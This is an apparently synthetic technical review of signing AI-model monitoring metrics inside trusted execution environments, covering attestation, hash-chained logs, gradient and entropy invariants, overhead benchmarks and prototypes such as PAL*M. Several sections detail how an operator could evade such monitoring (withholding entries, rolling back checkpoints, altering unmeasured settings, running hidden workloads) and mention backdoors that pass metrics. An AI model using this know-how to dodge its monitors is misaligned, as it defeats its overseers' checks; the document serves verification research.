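# Monitoring AI models with trusted execution environments: the overhead of signed metrics and the trust placed in chip vendors

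## Trusted execution environments, attestation and signed metrics

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and data the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it loaded there, and others can check the signature remotely. Nvidia extended the technology from ordinary processors to GPUs in 2023, which made it relevant to large AI models. Several researchers have since proposed using TEEs to monitor such models. The program that takes readings from a model would run inside a TEE and sign each reading, so that an outsider could detect any later change.

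The proposals address the difficulty of checking the figures that AI developers report about their models, such as the computation a training run used or a model's score on a safety test. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Whoever receives such a figure has only the developer's word that it is accurate. The developer may have run a different program from the one it describes, used a different model, or edited the result. Fields (2026), in *The Model State Attestation Framework*, a self-published design for signed monitoring, raises this problem with training logs and with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's intended use and performance. An outsider with the weights and training data could in principle recompute the figures, but developers guard both as trade secrets.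 O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, therefore look to chips that could report properties of a training run without exposing the model.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An auditor who has a program's hash can therefore recognise that exact program later, but can't tell from the hash what the program does.

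Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly this message. To show whose key it is, a second party signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a given holder, here a particular chip. The second party's key needs a certificate too, and so on up to a root key that the checker already has and accepts without further proof. For a TEE, the root key is normally the chip vendor's. Without this chain, the checker knows only that some key signed the hash, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

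### The parts of a TEE

A TEE's hardware isolates a protected area by blocking access from other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can ordinarily read all their memory. Main memory sits on separate chips, so many TEEs also encrypt data before it leaves the processor, using a key that no software can read. Someone who taps the wires between the processor and memory sees encrypted data but can still observe the pattern of reads and writes.

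While the machine starts up, the hardware and the early software hash each component before running it and fold the hash into a special register:

new value = H(old value, hash of the component)

Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, so the final value depends on every component and their order. The result is a *measurement*, which in this field means a hash of code or configuration, not a reading taken from a model. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a cascade in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues call such components roots of trust.

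During manufacture, the vendor burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip. This key usually certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the reports. A signed report, called a *quote*, contains the measurements and details of the hardware and firmware that recorded them.

### One attestation from nonce to accepted quote

In attestation, a remote party called the verifier uses a quote to check what a TEE is running. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word more loosely, applying it to assurances about a model's fairness or performance. *RFC 9334* distinguishes the verifier from the relying party, who acts on the result, since a regulator might leave the checking to a specialist service. In the simplest case, one auditor does both jobs, and a typical exchange runs as follows.

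1. The auditor picks a nonce, a random number never used before, and sends it to the TEE.
2. The program inside the TEE generates a new key pair. It keeps the private key in protected memory and hashes the public key together with the nonce.
3. The program hands this hash to the hardware, which writes it into a field of the quote reserved for such data, beside the measurements, and signs the whole with the attestation key.
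4. The auditor checks the signature and follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the vendor's root key.
5. The auditor recomputes the hash from the nonce and the public key. If it matches, the hardware made the quote after the auditor chose the nonce. A quote saved from last month, before somebody altered the machine, fails here.
6. The auditor compares the measurements with reference values, meaning the hashes of software the auditor has already approved. Out-of-date firmware or an open debugging interface is also a reason to refuse.

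An auditor who accepts the quote also accepts the public key from step 2. Any later message with a valid signature from that key came from the approved program in that TEE, provided the program and the hardware kept the private key secret. The auditor therefore does not need a new quote for every message.

The measurements mostly describe the software as it was at start-up, but a training run can last for months. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public draft led by the research organisation MITRE, object that a machine can pass its check at boot and load unauthorised code an hour later. Repeating the request with a fresh nonce helps little if the registers still hold the start-up values. Their draft adds repeated checks of the running kernel and its processes, by default every 60 seconds. This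 only partly solves the problem because, as they concede, the basic kernel checks miss code attached through the kernel's own tracing tools.

### Single programs, whole machines and GPUs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program. Developers had to write or adapt software for SGX, and early versions offered little protected memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, including the guest operating system. Ordinary software runs in such a *confidential virtual machine* with little or no change, but the auditor has more code to check. An SGX measurement can cover one small program, whereas a confidential virtual machine also includes a kernel, drivers and libraries, and a flaw in any of the more privileged parts could expose the signing key.

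*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of Nvidia's H100 GPU from IBM Research and Ohio State University, explains that the GPU's protection works only with a confidential virtual machine, such as TDX or SEV provides. A system that uses this protection therefore has to choose the virtual machine. Nvidia documents few of the internals, so the study relies on patents, instrumented drivers and intercepted calls.

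A GPU has its own processors and memory, and it must hold code and data in readable form to compute. The PCIe link between the GPU and the CPU runs outside the protected areas of both. In *confidential mode*, the GPU starts from firmware signed by Nvidia, then establishes a shared secret with the driver inside the virtual machine, from which both sides derive session keys. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes how, on the Hopper generation, encrypted data then passes through a "bounce buffer", a staging area between the virtual machine's encrypted memory and the GPU. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA platform need no changes.

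The protection differs by GPU generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its high-bandwidth memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs, so secure communication between H100s has to go through the host. The later B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system with a TDX virtual machine and encryption on both PCIe and NVLink.

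A GPU also has its own fused key and produces its own attestation report, so the auditor has two reports to check, usually from two vendors. An operator might try to combine a genuine virtual machine with a report from another GPU. Spina and colleagues guard against this by deriving the nonces for both reports from the same inputs, which lets the auditor tie the reports to one session. In their scheme, a machine with eight GPUs needs eight GPU reports, and the machine fails attestation if any of them fails.

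The GPU can also stay outside the TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) does this for older GPUs that have no confidential mode. It covers differentially private training, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one training record. A processor TEE generates the noise and holds the model's state, while an untrusted GPU does the heavy gradient computation. The TEE then recomputes a random part of the GPU's work to catch cheating. The assurance is probabilistic, but the auditor does not have to trust the GPU.

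### Metrics, signed metrics and invariants

A *metric* is a number computed from a model or its run, such as the gradient norm. At each training step, the gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the model's error, and the norm is the gradient's overall size. A sudden jump in the norm can be a sign of unstable training or corrupted data.

A *signed metric* is a metric that a program computes inside a TEE and signs with a key that attestation ties to that TEE. An example is the record "step 40,000, gradient norm 0.92" with such a signature. Fields proposes releasing the signing key only after the platform passes attestation, and adding each record to a hash-chained log, where every entry includes the hash of the previous one.

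A *monitored invariant* is a condition that a metric must keep meeting. Fields proposes to divide the gradient norm by its own exponential moving average, a running mean that gives recent steps the most weight, and to flag any step where the ratio exceeds a limit:

gradient norm / (moving average + ε) ≤ κ, with κ about 10

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the moving average is 0.8, a norm of 2.4 gives a ratio of 3 and passes, while a norm of 9.6 gives a ratio of 12 and counts as a breach. The paper calls the limit of 10 empirical but presents no experiment of its own to support it. A signature would make the ratio hard to forge, but it would not show that 10 is the right limit. Other invariants need no such threshold. For example, the hash of the weights must equal the one the auditor approved. Fields also suggests a minimum for the entropy of a model's outputs,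 which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations. This minimum is meant to catch models that lose variety after training on their own text.

### Three costs under one name

"Overhead" is the extra time or lost throughput relative to the same work without the protection. In discussions of signed monitoring, the word can refer to three different kinds of slowdown, and a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the others.

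Confidential mode slows a job down even when no metrics are signed. *Confidential LLM Inference* attributes the main overhead on current GPUs to encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU and to an added delay each time the CPU launches work on the GPU. A job that stays on the GPU for long stretches should therefore slow down less than one that keeps moving data back and forth.

Computing the metric adds its own overhead, which varies widely from one metric to another. The gradient norm adds almost none, because most training code for language models already calculates it to scale down gradients that are too large. Hashing the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, means reading 140 gigabytes. The most elaborate of the proposed metrics requires eigenvalues of a graph built from the model's internal representations. Fields would check it only every thousand steps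 or so, and keeps the computing budgets for a private version of the framework. The repeated work in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* is also overhead of this kind, because the TEE is checking a number that it did not compute itself.

Each record is short and needs only one hash and one signature, so the overhead of signing depends on the number of records, not the size of the model. Signing once per training step adds far less overhead than signing every word that a busy service generates. Requesting a fresh quote for each record would add even more, but the key pair from step 2 of the attestation makes this unnecessary.

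*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside a TEE. It reports a high overhead, but attributes much of it to running the model on a CPU, because the TEE had no GPU. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the overhead of signing.

### From protecting the customer to checking the operator

Chip vendors developed confidential virtual machines largely for cloud computing, where a customer rents a machine and the owner's staff control the hypervisor. The TEE is meant to keep the owner's staff out of the customer's virtual machine. Usually the customer chose the software, and so knows which hash to expect.

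Monitoring reverses these roles, because the operator is now the party being checked. The developer whose figures are in doubt runs the machines, or rents them under its own control, and may well have written the software inside the TEE. The auditor takes the customer's place but doesn't already know the code, so it must inspect the source and link it to the approved hash before it can rely on a matching measurement. Gloria Z treats this as a different problem from the classic cloud case for that reason. Phones offer a precedent, since manufacturers have long used TEEs to stop a phone's owner from copying films.

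Physical access is the most serious weakness when the developer being monitored holds the hardware. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's GPUs assumes an attacker who controls the host's software and can tamper with traffic on the PCIe link. It excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the connections inside, and it does not guarantee that the machine will stay available. A cloud customer may find these exclusions acceptable, since a cloud company has little to gain from dismantling its own servers to spy on a tenant. A developer with something to hide may have a stronger motive, and it has the hardware to itself for years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce rules on AI computing, describes TEE-backed software as relatively fast to deploy but probably not secure against sophisticated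 actors with unrestricted physical access. It suggests using such software for international agreements while more trustworthy hardware is being developed.

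## What a chain of signed metrics proves, and what it leaves open

Fields's Model State Attestation Framework, dated February 2026, is a self-published design with no reported implementation, and Fields concedes that the combined system "does not yet exist". The overhead figures come from other people's benchmarks and vendor documents. Fields also keeps the protocol for joining the parts, including the log format and the way one kind of evidence binds to the next, in a private version. This is awkward because Fields wants standards bodies to specify the protocol and leave the choice of metrics open. However, most of the argument depends only on a generic version of the log, which anyone can build.

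### Three tiers of evidence

The framework starts with a platform quote, which the machine produces at boot and after any change to its firmware, drivers or configuration. The quote covers the hardware and software around the model. As Fields notes, a genuine platform running a poisoned model still produces a valid quote.

The tier above the quote is a continuous stream of signed metrics. The program records the gradient norm at every training step, and output entropy and input drift once per batch or after a set number of requests. The top tier consists of periodic audits, perhaps monthly, with an extra one whenever a metric breaches its limit. These audits include benchmark results, bias tests and checks for contaminated training data. For some outputs, the developer might add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct while keeping the model's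 weights secret. Fields claims that the upper tiers would still help if the platform quote failed, but the key that signs the metrics depends on that quote.

The intended product is a "decision receipt". If a bank's model refused someone a loan and the applicant sued, the bank could use the receipt to show which weights the model had, which data it was trained on, and that its metrics were within their limits at the time.

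### The invariants and their limits

Fields calls the gradient test, which limits the norm to about ten times its moving average, the most production-ready of the five invariants. Whether this test can catch anything depends on two details that Fields leaves open. One is when the program takes the reading. Training code commonly clips gradients to a norm of 1.0, and a program that reads the norm after clipping would record a jump from 0.8 to 40 as a rise from 0.8 to 1. The other is the decay rate β of the moving average, which usually has this form:

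average_t = β · average_(t−1) + (1 − β) · norm_t

The baseline here includes the current norm. With β at 0.9, the ratio therefore never reaches the limit of 10, however large the spike. With β at 0.99, a sudden jump to more than eleven times the average breaches the limit, but steady growth of 5% per step does not. The ratio levels off at about 5.7, even though the norm grows about 130-fold in a hundred steps. A limit of 10 means little without a value for β, which Fields does not give.

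The entropy floor requires the model's output distribution p to stay varied:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) ≥ H_min

A model that gives four possible words equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one word 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. Fields sets no value for H_min and says only that it should preserve rare but important outputs. The motivating case is a medical model that trains on its own reports and gradually stops mentioning life-threatening findings such as a collapsed lung, while its prose remains fluent. Entropy is a poor way to detect such losses. If a finding that appears in one report out of a thousand disappears completely, the entropy over findings falls by roughly 0.01 bits at most, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

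A third condition limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D(p_t ‖ p_0) = Σ p_t(x) log(p_t(x) / p_0(x)) ≤ D_max

In this formula, p_0 is the distribution of inputs when the developer validated the model, and p_t is the distribution now. If medical questions rise from 10% of requests to 50%, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Fields again gives no limit. The paper presents this as a test of "representational drift", but the formula depends only on the inputs, so an operator could replace the model without changing the result.

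The structural condition concerns Dirichlet energy. It treats the things a model represents as nodes v of a graph, with an internal vector f(v) for each, and adds up the squared differences between connected nodes:

E(f) = Σ ‖f(v_i) − f(v_j)‖², over all connected pairs (i, j)

The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. The actual limit, however, applies to something else, namely 10 to 20 eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes which nodes are connected:

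0.8 ≤ λ_k ≤ 1.2

According to Fields, the model's internal structure below this band is intact but "fossilized", so the model no longer uses it, and above the band the structure fragments. Doubling every vector would quadruple the energy but leave the connections, and hence the eigenvalues, unchanged. The band also doesn't fit an ordinary unweighted graph, where the largest eigenvalue is at least 2 if there is even one connection. It could only suit a rescaled Laplacian, which Fields does not specify. No experiment in the paper supports either bound.

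The remaining invariant applies to models that control physical or trading systems. A quantity V that measures distance from a stable state must shrink at a minimum rate, dV/dt ≤ −αV, throughout a certified region. Most large language models have no such control loop to analyse.

### Building the log

Signing each metric separately would prevent an operator from changing a number unnoticed, but the operator could still delete or reorder entries. The program inside the TEE therefore links the entries in a hash chain, where each entry includes a hash of the previous one.

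1. It generates a key pair and places the hash of the public key, together with the auditor's nonce, in the quote.
2. It computes a starting value h_0 from details that identify the run, such as the nonce, the hash of the initial weights and the configuration.
3. At step t, it computes the metric m_t and then a new hash, h_t = H(h_(t−1), t, m_t).
4. It signs h_t and sends out the counter t, the metric, the hash and the signature. It keeps h_t in protected memory for the next step.

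The inputs to the hash need fixed lengths or clear separators. Otherwise entry 1 with the value 23 and entry 12 with the value 3 could both become the string "123". Because h_5 depends on h_4, which depends on h_3 and so on, a signature on h_5 covers all five entries and their order.

The auditor then checks the log in this order:

1. Check the quote's signature, certificates, nonce and measurements.
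2. Hash the public key supplied with the log and confirm that the quote contains the result.
3. Recompute h_0 from the details of the run.
4. Go through the entries, confirm that each counter is one higher than the last, and recompute each hash.
5. Check the signatures, or at least the one on the final hash.
6. Compare the metrics with their limits.

The limits come last because a gradient ratio of 3 is no evidence of anything until the auditor knows which program computed it.

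Suppose a log has five gradient ratios, and the third, 12.4, exceeded the limit. The operator changes it to 2.4 before handing the log over. The table uses invented three-character codes in place of full hashes.

| Entry | Value in the TEE | Signed hash | Value the auditor receives | Hash the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 7c1 | 1.1 | 7c1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | e40 | 0.9 | e40 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 93b | 2.4 | 06d |
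| 4 | 1.3 | 2fa | 1.3 | b19 |
| 5 | 1.0 | d58 | 1.0 | 4e7 |

Entries 4 and 5 also fail, although nobody changed them, because their hashes depend on entry 3. If the auditor starts again from the signed hash 93b, entry 4 passes, which narrows the alteration down to entry 3. The operator could replace 93b with 06d but has no key to sign the new hash. Deleting the entry would also be detectable, because the counter would jump from 2 to 4. The auditor can recover the original number by trying all 1,000 values below 100 with one decimal place, since only 12.4 gives the signed hash.

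One manipulation does pass every check. The operator can hand over the first two entries and claim that the run ended there.

### One signature for many entries

A long chain is inefficient for checking a single entry. To verify entry 3 against a signature on the millionth hash, the auditor needs every entry from the third onwards. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. It signs only the root.

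To prove entry 3 out of eight, an operator supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and should arrive at the signed root. For about a million entries, the operator supplies only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Fields uses both constructions, with a chain for the continuous metrics and a signed, timestamped Merkle root over the platform evidence, metrics and audits together. The tree lets an auditor check one benchmark result without seeing the rest of the record. Hashing alone doesn't fully hide the other entries, though, because the same trial and error that recovered 12.4 could recover a neighbouring entry from its hash. To prevent this, the program would have to add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it, and the operator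 would reveal that value only for the entries it discloses.

Signing in batches also lets an operator keep unfavorable metrics from being signed. The entries in a batch have no signature until the program signs the root above them, and the operator can stop the machine before that happens.

### From valid numbers to the model's behaviour

If every check passes and the hardware and its vendor are trustworthy, the approved program produced these values in this order. The auditor still has to decide whether the values reveal much about the model.

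Fields acknowledges that each metric reduces billions of parameters to one number, and that two models with the same gradient norms can behave quite differently. Fields also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. An operator who knows the metrics can satisfy them while pursuing something they don't measure. The paper's examples are backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input activates. One such attack lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than 1%. Another replaces a single attention head, a small component of the network, and succeeds more than 99.55% of the time.

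Fields replies that an attacker would struggle to satisfy five kinds of invariant at once, and that the periodic audits use different methods from the continuous metrics. The first argument is weak because a backdoor doesn't require unstable gradients or repetitive output. A developer who trained one into a model during an otherwise ordinary run would probably meet all the limits without trying. The audits are more promising, though they can detect only what somebody thought to test for. Fields calls both defences probabilistic but doesn't estimate the probabilities.

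The paper also relies partly on Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The theorem does not rule out checking a language model with a fixed maximum input length, because someone could in principle run the model on every possible input. In practice, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test. Fields is therefore still right that evidence that training followed the approved process does not guarantee that the resulting model is safe.

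### Settings that the measurement misses

The program may also behave differently from what the auditor expects because it reads settings that its hash does not cover. Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for this kind of system to fail, since an operator can exploit one without breaking any cryptography. The measurement has to include any environment variables, feature flags and command-line arguments that affect the result. For example, a monitoring program might read its gradient limit from a file outside the measurement and report only whether each step passed. If the operator raises the limit from 10 to 1,000, the TEE will still produce valid signatures, but a pass will no longer show that the gradient stayed within the original limit.

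The settings can be measured as well. Spina and colleagues recommend hashing the checker's policy, including its thresholds and the list of enabled checks, and they treat the files that define a model's safety filters the same way. In their design, the platform vendor fixes the reference values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and even a customer with valid credentials can't override them. To monitor a developer, the auditor would need a comparable veto over these values, or the developer could approve its own modified monitor.

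Ordinary machine-learning code is hard to cover completely because much of it is in Python, and programs may load or generate scripts while they run. Spina and colleagues warn that Linux's built-in tool for hashing files as they load may miss such code, since it works best on compiled programs and fixed files. They suggest watching the program's system calls and network connections for unusual activity, but acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the expected profile will not trigger an alarm.

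Model weights pose a similar difficulty. Gloria Z points out that a careless hashing scheme could let two substantially different models share a hash, for example if it leaves the order of the values unspecified or runs too early in the loading process. Spina and colleagues would avoid hashing the weights at boot, since the files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and rely instead on authenticated encryption, which attaches a short tag to the encrypted file so that decryption fails if anyone without the key has altered it. They consider this equivalent to hashing, which may be true in a cloud, where the customer holds the key and distrusts the host. But in monitoring, the developer may hold the key and could encrypt a different model with an equally valid tag, so an auditor would still need a proper hash of the weights.

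### Withheld entries and restored states

An operator who can't alter the log may still withhold part of it. The May 2026 version of the draft by Spina and colleagues covers this in more detail than the public text of Fields's framework. In the draft, a checker inside the TEE compares the evidence with reference values and returns a verdict of pass, alert or fail. A second component, the publisher, signs the verdict together with a timestamp, the machine's identifier and a counter, then streams the signed verdict to whoever relies on it. The attestation evidence includes the hash of the publisher's public key, as in the generic log.

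The counter rises by one with each event, and the recipient rejects any event whose number is not higher than the last. This prevents an operator from replaying an old pass. But this rule alone would let a recipient accept event 8 right after event 5. The signature the draft specifies also doesn't cover the previous event's hash, so the events don't form a chain. An auditor who worries about omissions should also require consecutive numbers.

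The draft treats silence from an operator as a fault. It recommends a time limit of twice the reporting interval, or 120 seconds at the default setting. After that, the machine counts as failed, and under a pattern that Spina and colleagues recommend, it also loses the keys it needs to decrypt its data. Hiding a bad result is then about as bad for the operator as reporting it. But a broken cable would trigger the same rule as dishonesty. The draft excludes denial of service from its scope, because the host can always stop the virtual machine or drop its network traffic. Large training runs have frequent hardware failures, so their auditors would have to decide how many interruptions to excuse.

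Rollback, the restoration of an older state, is harder to catch because training teams routinely return to a saved checkpoint when something goes wrong. Suppose the gradient ratio crosses its limit at step 1,001. The operator stops the machine, restores the model and log from step 900, and continues with different data. The program then signs a second, equally valid version of steps 901 to 1,001, and the auditor receives only this version. The restart requires a new key and a new quote, so the auditor can tell that training was interrupted but not how far the first attempt got. In the MITRE draft, a reboot resets the counter, and the recipient must attest the machine again and carry over no trust from before the reboot. This protects the recipient's verdict on the machine's present state but does not show what happened in the discarded steps.

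An outside witness would close most of the gap. If the program sends each hash to a party the operator does not control, the witness already holds the hash for step 1,001 when the second version arrives. The witness needs only 32 bytes per entry. It can also record when each hash arrived, which helps because a hash chain fixes the order of the entries but not their dates. Fields and Spina et al. both propose public append-only logs such as Rekor, a service of the Sigstore project. Spina et al. write that any discrepancy between the public log and the publisher's stream would irrefutably prove a lie, but a network failure could also explain a missing event. Two signed entries with the same number and different contents would be much harder to explain, unless the operator had declared a restart.

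A witness can catch more if it receives hashes more often. If the program sends only every hundredth hash, an operator could redo up to 99 steps undetected. A hardware counter that cannot run backwards adds a defence inside the machine. The program advances the counter with every entry and will not resume from a saved state whose number is lower than the counter's.

In Fields's design, the metrics themselves leave the TEE and go to the auditor, whereas Spina and colleagues publish only the verdicts, because the raw evidence includes kernel memory layouts that are sensitive and very large. An auditor who sees only "pass" can't distinguish a gradient ratio of 3 from one of 9.9, or apply a stricter limit afterwards. Their draft also includes little yet on metrics of the model itself. It mentions drift in a model's outputs as a signal that outside tools might supply, and leaves the format to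 a future revision. It also leaves attestation of training across several machines to future work, so it does not yet cover the runs that governments would most want to monitor.

### Computation that never enters the log

Even a complete and accurate log covers only the virtual machine that produced it. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". The operator controls the hypervisor and can start a second confidential virtual machine that runs another model without monitoring. The two machines are isolated from each other, so the monitored one cannot detect the other.

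Gloria Z gives an example of how little computation an operator would need to hide. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and 1% of this capacity goes to undeclared work:

100 GPUs × 10^15 operations per second = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 operations ÷ 10^17 per second = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

The strict threshold of 10^24 operations comes from a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Gloria Z rounds the result to about 100 days and calls it rough. It holds only if the GPUs sustain their full speed, and at 40% of that speed the hidden run would take about 289 days. The choice of threshold matters even more, because the same 100 GPUs at full speed would need almost 32 years to reach the 10^26 operations in the revoked US executive order. To keep the hidden total below 10^24 over a full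 year, an auditor would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the data centre's capacity, which is equivalent to 32 GPUs.

Requiring every GPU in the building to attest that it is running the approved software would help, provided the auditor knows about every GPU. Gloria Z suggests several further checks. The auditor could meter the facility's power use and network traffic and compare them with the declared work, since training and inference have different patterns. Counters on the chip could track how much computation it performs, although such counters can leak secrets from a TEE. The auditor could also send a GPU a challenge that it can answer in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. This makes it harder to swap in another model, but the deadline must be too short for the GPU to load the weights on demand.

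An operator could hide work from the power meter by exaggerating the declared work. If the declared jobs supposedly use 100% of the GPUs' capacity but really use 99%, the hidden work can use the remaining 1% and bring power consumption up to the expected level. Recomputation is a more direct check, in which the auditor reruns randomly selected declared jobs and compares the results and the resources used. If 1% of the declared jobs are made up, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whatever the total number of jobs. If the operator instead exaggerates every job by 1%, more sampling hardly helps, because the auditor has to measure each job's actual resource use with an error below 1%. Gloria Z hopes that a combination of methods will produce a tight enough bound but lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

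### Why recomputed metrics need tolerance bands

Recomputation is also hard because GPUs often don't give the same answer twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A GPU divides a large sum among thousands of threads and, in some operations, adds their results in whatever order they finish. Fields cites a 2024 experiment in which 1,000 models trained on identical inputs were completely non-reproducible.

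The signature on the original metric remains valid, but an auditor who repeats the step may not get the same number. Fields therefore replaces exact matches with tolerance bands for all continuous metrics and sets their width according to how much the hardware varies. Entry counters and hashes of stored weights don't need bands, because counting and copying involve no rounding.

A wider tolerance band causes fewer false alarms but misses larger alterations. Suppose honest repetitions of a gradient norm calculation have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5%. A band of three standard deviations, or ±1.5%, would produce about 270 false alarms in 100,000 checks. At five standard deviations, or ±2.5%, false alarms almost disappear, but an operator can shift any single value by 1.5% with only about a 2% chance of detection. The auditor can recover some of the lost sensitivity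 by averaging. If the errors are independent, the mean over 10,000 checks has a standard deviation of only 0.005%, so a constant shift of 0.1% stands out clearly, although an operator who alters only a few steps would still escape detection.

The differences also accumulate over a run, since each step starts from the weights the last one produced. An auditor should therefore start each check from a saved checkpoint whose hash is already in the log and repeat only a few steps, rather than repeat a long run from the beginning and compare the end results.

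Mixture-of-experts models make suspicious outputs harder to interpret. They send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference or random load balancing can change which experts receive it. An operator could then blame a suspicious output on an unlucky choice of experts. Fields would make the routing deterministic and log the chosen experts, but only for the requests that the operator has to attest. If the operator can tell in advance which requests those are, it can use the approved model for them and a different one for the rest.

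Fields also suggests deterministic execution for high-assurance cases generally, which would allow much narrower bands on the same hardware and software. Fields warns that this would significantly reduce performance but gives no figure.

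## Prototypes that sign claims about models, and what the signing costs

Fields's framework has no implementation, but several research groups have built and timed systems that sign narrower claims about models. Most of these claims concern a finished job, such as a score on a test. The reported overheads range from under 0.01% to almost 4,000%. They vary with how long the underlying job takes, how much data the program has to hash, and whether the baseline already runs inside a TEE. The signature itself accounts for little of the variation.

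### Claims about finished jobs

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a system, Laminator, meant to make model cards checkable. Laminator runs a Python script in an enclave, Intel's word for an SGX TEE. The script hashes the input files as it loads them, performs its task, hashes the output and puts the result in a quote.

Different scripts support different claims. One reports how a dataset breaks down by sex or race. Another trains a model and signs the hashes of the data, the architecture, the settings and the finished model. Others compute a model's accuracy or fairness on a test set, or tie a single answer to the model and input that produced it. An auditor can link these claims by matching their hashes. If the training claim and the accuracy claim contain the same model hash, the accuracy score is for the model produced by that training run.

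Duddu and colleagues ran their tests on census records, face images and film reviews, with models of 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. Their baseline was the same job in the same enclave without the hashing and the quote, so their figures exclude the overhead of SGX itself. The added overhead was at most about 2% for dataset statistics, 0.32% for training and 0.35% for accuracy. The largest text model trained for almost 60 hours, and producing its signed claim added 0.12 seconds.

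The percentages are this low partly because CPUs are slow at training models. An image model with 9.2 million parameters needed more than five hours for ten passes through 11,852 thumbnail photographs. Producing the claim took 1.18 seconds, or about 0.01% of the training time. If a GPU had finished the training in one minute, the same 1.18 seconds would have been about 2%.

A valid quote doesn't show that the approved script was correct. If a developer trains with differential privacy, for example, Duddu and colleagues can confirm that the training used it but not that the implementation delivers the promised privacy. An auditor also can't judge the quality of a secret dataset from its hash, so Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside bodies, which the auditor has to trust in addition to Intel.

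### Large models and data on disk

Laminator runs only on CPUs, which are too slow for large language models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a successor, *PAL\*M*, which uses a TDX confidential virtual machine and an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. The evidence now includes the GPU's attestation report. They trained GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, on BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. They also fine-tuned and tested three newer models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B.

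Language-model datasets are often too large for memory, so training programs read records from disk as needed. The host controls the disk and could change a record after the program hashes the file but before training uses the record. Atlas, an earlier system that signs each step in a model's production, has this weakness because it hashes whole files, according to Chantasantitam and colleagues. Atlas also leaves the GPU outside its trusted hardware.

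PAL\*M hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M therefore multiplies the hashes together:

dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod q

Here q is a 2,048-bit prime. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product. Each hash includes the record's position, so the final value changes if the host supplies record 7 when the program requested record 3.

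The table gives some of the measured times. The baseline is again the same job inside the TEE, without PAL\*M's hashing and attestation. The last column shows the extra time relative to that baseline.

| Job | Baseline | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Train GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tune Llama, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
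| Test Llama on MMLU, data in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.6% |
| Test Llama on MMLU, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Compute BookCorpus statistics, data on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 74% |
| Answer one prompt with Llama | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |
| Answer 50 prompts with Llama | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 12.8% |

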